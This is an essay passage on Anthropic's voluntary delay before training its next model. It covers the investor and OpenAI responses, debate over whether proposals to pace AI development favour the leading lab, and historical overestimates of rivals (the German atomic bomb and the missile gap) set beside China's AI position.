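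Outsiders can't easily tell whether the six weeks were a sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend its computing power on the later stages anyway. Anthropic could then present an ordinary gap between training runs as a pause. Another commenter replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that somebody inside would expose it if it were false. The transfer of more than 100 people is also hard to explain as part of a normal schedule. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic showed them its training plan from before November and let them publish the answer.

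### What shareholders and rivals did next

This pause didn't frighten investors, although pauses are supposed to. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on November 30 and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. That added about $260 billion to the company's value, based on the larger share count.

The rest of the market explains little of this rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day. If Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the index, they would have risen 2.9%, which leaves an abnormal return of about 13%. But nobody knows how closely the shares follow the index, because they had traded on only six earlier days.

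The 13% rise can't be attributed to the delay alone. The shares had also risen 11% the previous Friday, before the public had heard of any delay, after falling as low as $73.85 earlier that week, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Over the weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a way to break some encryption. Monday's opening price reflected both the rumours and the essay, and more than half of the day's rise came after the opening.

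The later gains in Anthropic's shares fit the cryptography news better than the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported a new high of $123.18 on December 3, as investors weighed official statements about the threat to current encryption. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, pointed to Anthropic's expected entry into the Nasdaq 100, which would lead index funds to buy more shares.

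The delay may even have made Anthropic look further ahead, although pausing ordinarily reduces a lab's actual lead and may have reduced Anthropic's by two or three days. If a company says it needs more time to protect its next model from thieves, an investor who has just heard a rumour of an encryption breakthrough may conclude that it is true. A voluntary delay also suggests confidence, because a company that feared being overtaken would be less likely to announce one.

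At most, we can say that a short delay by a company investors already admired didn't cause a visible sell-off. Investors might react very differently to a longer pause, or to the same delay by a lab they thought was losing. There is a little more evidence from an earlier stop in the summer, when the American government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. Investors still bought its shares in record amounts that autumn.

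OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Altman explaining that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. But in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reported no change to OpenAI's training or release schedule, either to match Anthropic's delay or to take advantage of it.

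Five days is too short to learn much about a rival's plans. OpenAI could be using the delay to catch up without announcing it, and a decision to start a big training run early wouldn't become public until the model came out months later.

### Do these calls serve the leader?

People have long suspected that labs ask for rules because the rules would hurt their competitors more. Amodei mentions that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning it wants to shape regulation for its own benefit. He also argues that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could fairly ask which labs' advantage this would protect.

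A simple calculation supports the critics. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and every lab agrees to work at half speed. The difference in capability stays the same, but the second lab now takes six months to reach the leader's current level, so the leader has the best model for twice as long. If customers choose the best model, an agreement that is equally strict for every lab is worth more to the leader.

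A limit on how capable models may become, by contrast, works against the leader, which reaches it first and has to wait while the others catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed the kind of limit that suited its rank. On the same day, OpenAI, whose best public model was second on the main index, proposed a capability limit, and Anthropic, which was first, proposed a speed limit.

The details don't fit that suggestive pattern very well. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, and such a rule would stop the leader first. His waiting period applies to models that significantly advance the frontier, so it might barely affect a lab that is far behind. OpenAI supported pacing in September, when it was claiming to have the best model, and again in November, when it didn't. In April Altman had dismissed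 Anthropic's warnings as marketing. His position changed most after OpenAI's own accident, which gave him a better reason to worry than any ranking of the labs.

It is hard to tell whether a company is sincere when doing what it says is right also serves its interests. Choices that go against its interests are better evidence. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the record is mixed. In his view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

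Mowshowitz also cites Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company in second place. This weakens the argument, often made by leading labs, that they can't slow down because they need their lead to raise standards elsewhere. If so, Anthropic could fall behind and keep much of its good influence, while no longer encouraging everyone else to go faster. Whether that would be better overall depends on who took the lead and how careful they were, and Anthropic's leaders have little confidence that a rival would be as careful as Anthropic.

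Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead (see the next section). His one promise that doesn't depend on rivals is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. Lifland's group would rather stop AI research as soon as possible, to buy time to negotiate an international slowdown.

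Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative than the one in November. If OpenAI or Google has released a better model by then, Anthropic will have to choose between its new safety standard and its rank. Extending the delay while visibly behind would be strong evidence that Anthropic values the standard more than its rank. Starting on time would be less informative, because the security work might be finished. The embedded evaluators would be the only outsiders who could tell.

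## Mistaken beliefs about national leads

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because, as Lifland quotes him, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". How strong this reason is depends on how close China is, and outsiders can't inspect the unreleased models of Chinese or American labs. American officials also feared rivals whose progress they couldn't see during the races for the atomic bomb and long-range missiles. Historians have since found out how far along those rivals were.

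### The German bomb

German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had a uranium research programme by April 1939. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, German and American reactor experiments were still comparable in October 1940, so the Americans had good reason to worry at first.

Wellerstein (2015) recounts in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Allied fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. In June of that year, Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German programme, but he assumed that German scientists were as clever as his colleagues and had reached the same conclusions.

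The Germans had concluded that a bomb would take more effort than Germany could spare and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. Hitler decided against a crash programme that same month, according to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Each side assumed the enemy saw the problem as it did. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes how ten German physicists held by the British after the war still thought they were far ahead when they heard about Hiroshima. They had never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi had managed in Chicago in December 1942.

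It is hard to say how much the fear of Germany sped up the American bomb. The United States moved from research to production just as the fear peaked, but Wellerstein links both to scientists' growing confidence that a bomb would work. People who think a weapon is feasible will want to build it and worry that an enemy is building it too. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine, but notes that it also helped Compton argue for the faster programme he wanted.

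By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but wouldn't treat the question as settled while any doubt remained. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

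In late November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe, found documents at the University of Strasbourg showing that Germany's atomic bomb project had never got beyond research and development. Groves doesn't seem to have been fully convinced until the following spring, when the team seized most of Germany's uranium.

The Manhattan Project continued despite the Strasbourg discovery. It tested a bomb eight months later, and the United States dropped two on Japan within weeks of the test. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist who left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos because Germany was no longer a threat. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that colleagues who stayed most often cited curiosity about whether the bomb would work, though some hoped to shorten the war with Japan and others feared for their careers.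 He also recalls Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

The correction made little difference because by then the bomb had other purposes. The Bulletin's article defends the scientists' decision to start in 1942, given what they knew. But it argues that better intelligence might have delayed nuclear weapons everywhere, since the Soviet Union built its own bomb so quickly by stealing American secrets.

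### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and many Americans concluded that it was ahead in rockets. They feared that it would soon have enough intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to destroy the American bomber force in a surprise attack. Forecasts come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a declassified intelligence estimate:

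| Date of estimate | Period it covered | American estimates of Soviet ICBMs | Number later established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | CIA 100, Air Force 500 | 2 at the end of the year |
| 1960 | Mid-1961 | Army and Navy 50, CIA 150, Air Force 200 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50 to 100 | 4 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 (the Air Force thought about 50) | 4 |

The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961, ten times as many as the Soviet Union. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear adviser to the government, later wrote that the September 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four. The declassified text gives 10 to 25, so even this corrected estimate was several times too high.

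The Arms Control Association traces much of the error to a confusion between what the Soviet Union could build and what it was likely to build. Until January 1960, officials gave Congress estimates of how many missiles the Soviets could build, and people compared them with the number the United States actually planned. Historians at the JFK Library's conference *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* added other causes. The CIA had no case officer in the Soviet Union at the time. At a 1955 air show, Soviet pilots flew the same bombers past foreign observers several times, which led analysts to forecast 500 bombers. When the CIA showed that Soviet factories couldn't be building that many, the same figure reappeared in missile forecasts.

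The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. He had chosen to wait for better missiles and spend more on consumer goods. He knew this had left him behind, and he was afraid the Americans would exploit his weakness. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". A spy in the Pentagon gave him access to the American estimates, so he could check whether the Americans believed him.

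John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that cast doubt on it but didn't want to reveal the flights. Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that Kennedy wasn't simply uninformed until he took office. But the official forecasts were still far too high in 1960, and he chose to believe the highest ones, from the Air Force.

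### Did the belief drive the build-up?

Between June and September 1961, the official estimate of the Soviet missile force fell by three quarters or more, though the force itself had hardly changed. If belief in a missile gap had been driving American plans, those plans should have shrunk. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that the government was planning at least 1,000 Minuteman missiles before the revision. Afterwards, officials asked only whether 1,000 was enough, and the Air Force wanted 10,000.

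One explanation is that other interests drove the build-up all along. The journalist Fred Kaplan told an audience at the JFK Library that the Air Force had a vested interest in high estimates of Soviet missiles, because they meant a bigger budget for American ones. The Arms Control Association agrees that the Air Force and the Democrats both benefited, but thinks their motives are hard to establish. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, privately blamed "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon", who presumably believed what they were saying.

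McNamara gave another explanation in 1967, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. He said the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, so the United States built its own in case it did. The September estimate partly supports him, since it predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. But that estimate had halved or quartered some earlier forecasts for the same date, and the American plan still didn't change.

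The defence budget is also ambiguous evidence, because missiles can't account for all of its growth in 1961. In October Kennedy cited a 14% increase since the start of the year, according to Weapons and Warfare. He was answering a question about Berlin, where the Soviet Union was threatening the Western powers' position, and the increase included two extra army divisions.

The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) objected to the lesson people drew from the missile gap, arguing that the United States had overestimated Soviet forces for about three years and then underestimated them for much longer. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* also describes the later underestimates. Analysts in the 1960s hadn't realised how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice "to match or exceed US guided missile deployments". The mistaken American belief in a race may therefore have helped start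 a real one, although the Soviet Union would probably have built a larger force anyway.

### How far behind is China?

American labs are ahead by most measures of capability. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (May 2026) gives the United States the lead in frontier models and advanced computing power, and China the advantage in cheap models, energy and rapid adoption across the economy. CEPA noted in August that DeepSeek's V4 Flash came close to Anthropic's best coding model, and that its output cost about 28 cents where the same amount cost $25 elsewhere. CEPA also cited a forecast that Huawei could meet half of China's demand for computing power by 2028, despite American export controls on chips.

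Neither source gives the gap in months, but we can make a rough estimate from public rankings. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their 12-point gap to the leader on Artificial Analysis' October index roughly measures China's position. OpenAI's flagship gained half a point a week that autumn, and at that rate the gap equals about 24 weeks of progress. The 3-point gap on the old index would equal perhaps six weeks, though the two scales differ.

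Unreleased models could widen the gap. If American labs' best internal models are 15 weeks ahead of their public ones, as OpenAI's scores loosely suggested, and Chinese labs have released their best models, the real lead is about nine months. Chinese labs may well have better unreleased models too, which would make the lead smaller.

Even losing six full weeks of progress would use up only a quarter of a 24-week lead. The Chinese threat is therefore a much better argument against a long pause by American labs than against a delay like Anthropic's. Lifland accepts that the American lead is far too short for the years of slowdown he thinks safety requires. He sees this as a reason to negotiate with China during the pause he favours, and to resume research only if talks fail and China seems determined to race.

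### Are Chinese labs racing for the same thing?

Many American labs are trying to build AGI, and some officials think the first country to get it will gain a lasting military advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the Chinese government has a different goal. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, promotes the use of AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan mentions general AI only cautiously, and the government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into the single large project that a state-led race would require.

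Transformer acknowledges that the heads of three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, though their companies have far less money to do it with. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world.

JPMorganChase accepts that the United States and China are pursuing different AI strategies but still calls their competition a "two-country race". It expects China to develop models with hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos. A country can build a dangerous model without aiming for superintelligence, so American officials could be right to worry about China's labs even if they are wrong about its goal.

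### Can talk of a race create one?

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, has since called the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could be self-fulfilling. An article in Transformer, by his co-author on a forthcoming paper, explains how. American officials who believe in the race cut regulation and try to hold China back. Chinese officials then see a rival seeking dominance, which weakens the people in China who argue for caution. If China speeds up in response, the Americans will take this as proof they were right.

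Some of the people telling this story benefit from it, as the Air Force did from the missile gap. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer discloses that it has an interest too, because its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which supports strict export controls.

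According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a LessWrong post, people often dismiss diplomacy by saying that China would race whatever the United States did. If that is true, American restraint would only shrink the American lead. But if China's effort depends partly on what the United States does, restraint might slow both countries, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's models when each side can see the other.

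There is fairly good evidence that Beijing isn't pursuing AGI at all costs, but much less that American rhetoric could push it to do so. Transformer's most direct example is one participant at a Shanghai conference, who said the American government's AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, so the rhetoric hasn't prevented all cooperation.

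### From governments to companies

The German bomb and the missile gap are famous partly because the fears were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often a feared rival is really behind. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. Houghton notes in a history of atomic intelligence that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, almost four years before American experts expected it. An AI lab that assumed its rivals were always weaker than they looked could be badly surprised too.

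Companies know more about each other than wartime enemies did, because they can buy each other's products and hire each other's staff. A lab that overestimates a competitor also risks losing money rather than a war. But a rival's best model may be harder to assess than an enemy's missiles were. Khrushchev had to hide a shortage of missiles, which are large and launch from pads that a satellite can photograph. The Bulletin's article cites a warning from the AI researcher Missy Cummings that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake.

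Compton's mistake is probably the easiest one for a lab to repeat. A lab that has just found a better way to train models, and knows nothing about its rival's research, may assume that the rival has found it too. That is sometimes true, since the labs employ similar people who read the same papers, but Compton could have given the same reasons for his mistaken assumption about German physicists.

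A correction to a lab's belief may also come too late to slow the lab down, as it did for the Manhattan Project and the Air Force. A lab that learns its rival is far behind will still have customers to serve and computing contracts to pay for. Outside evaluators might have more influence if they could reassure the lab before it signed those contracts.
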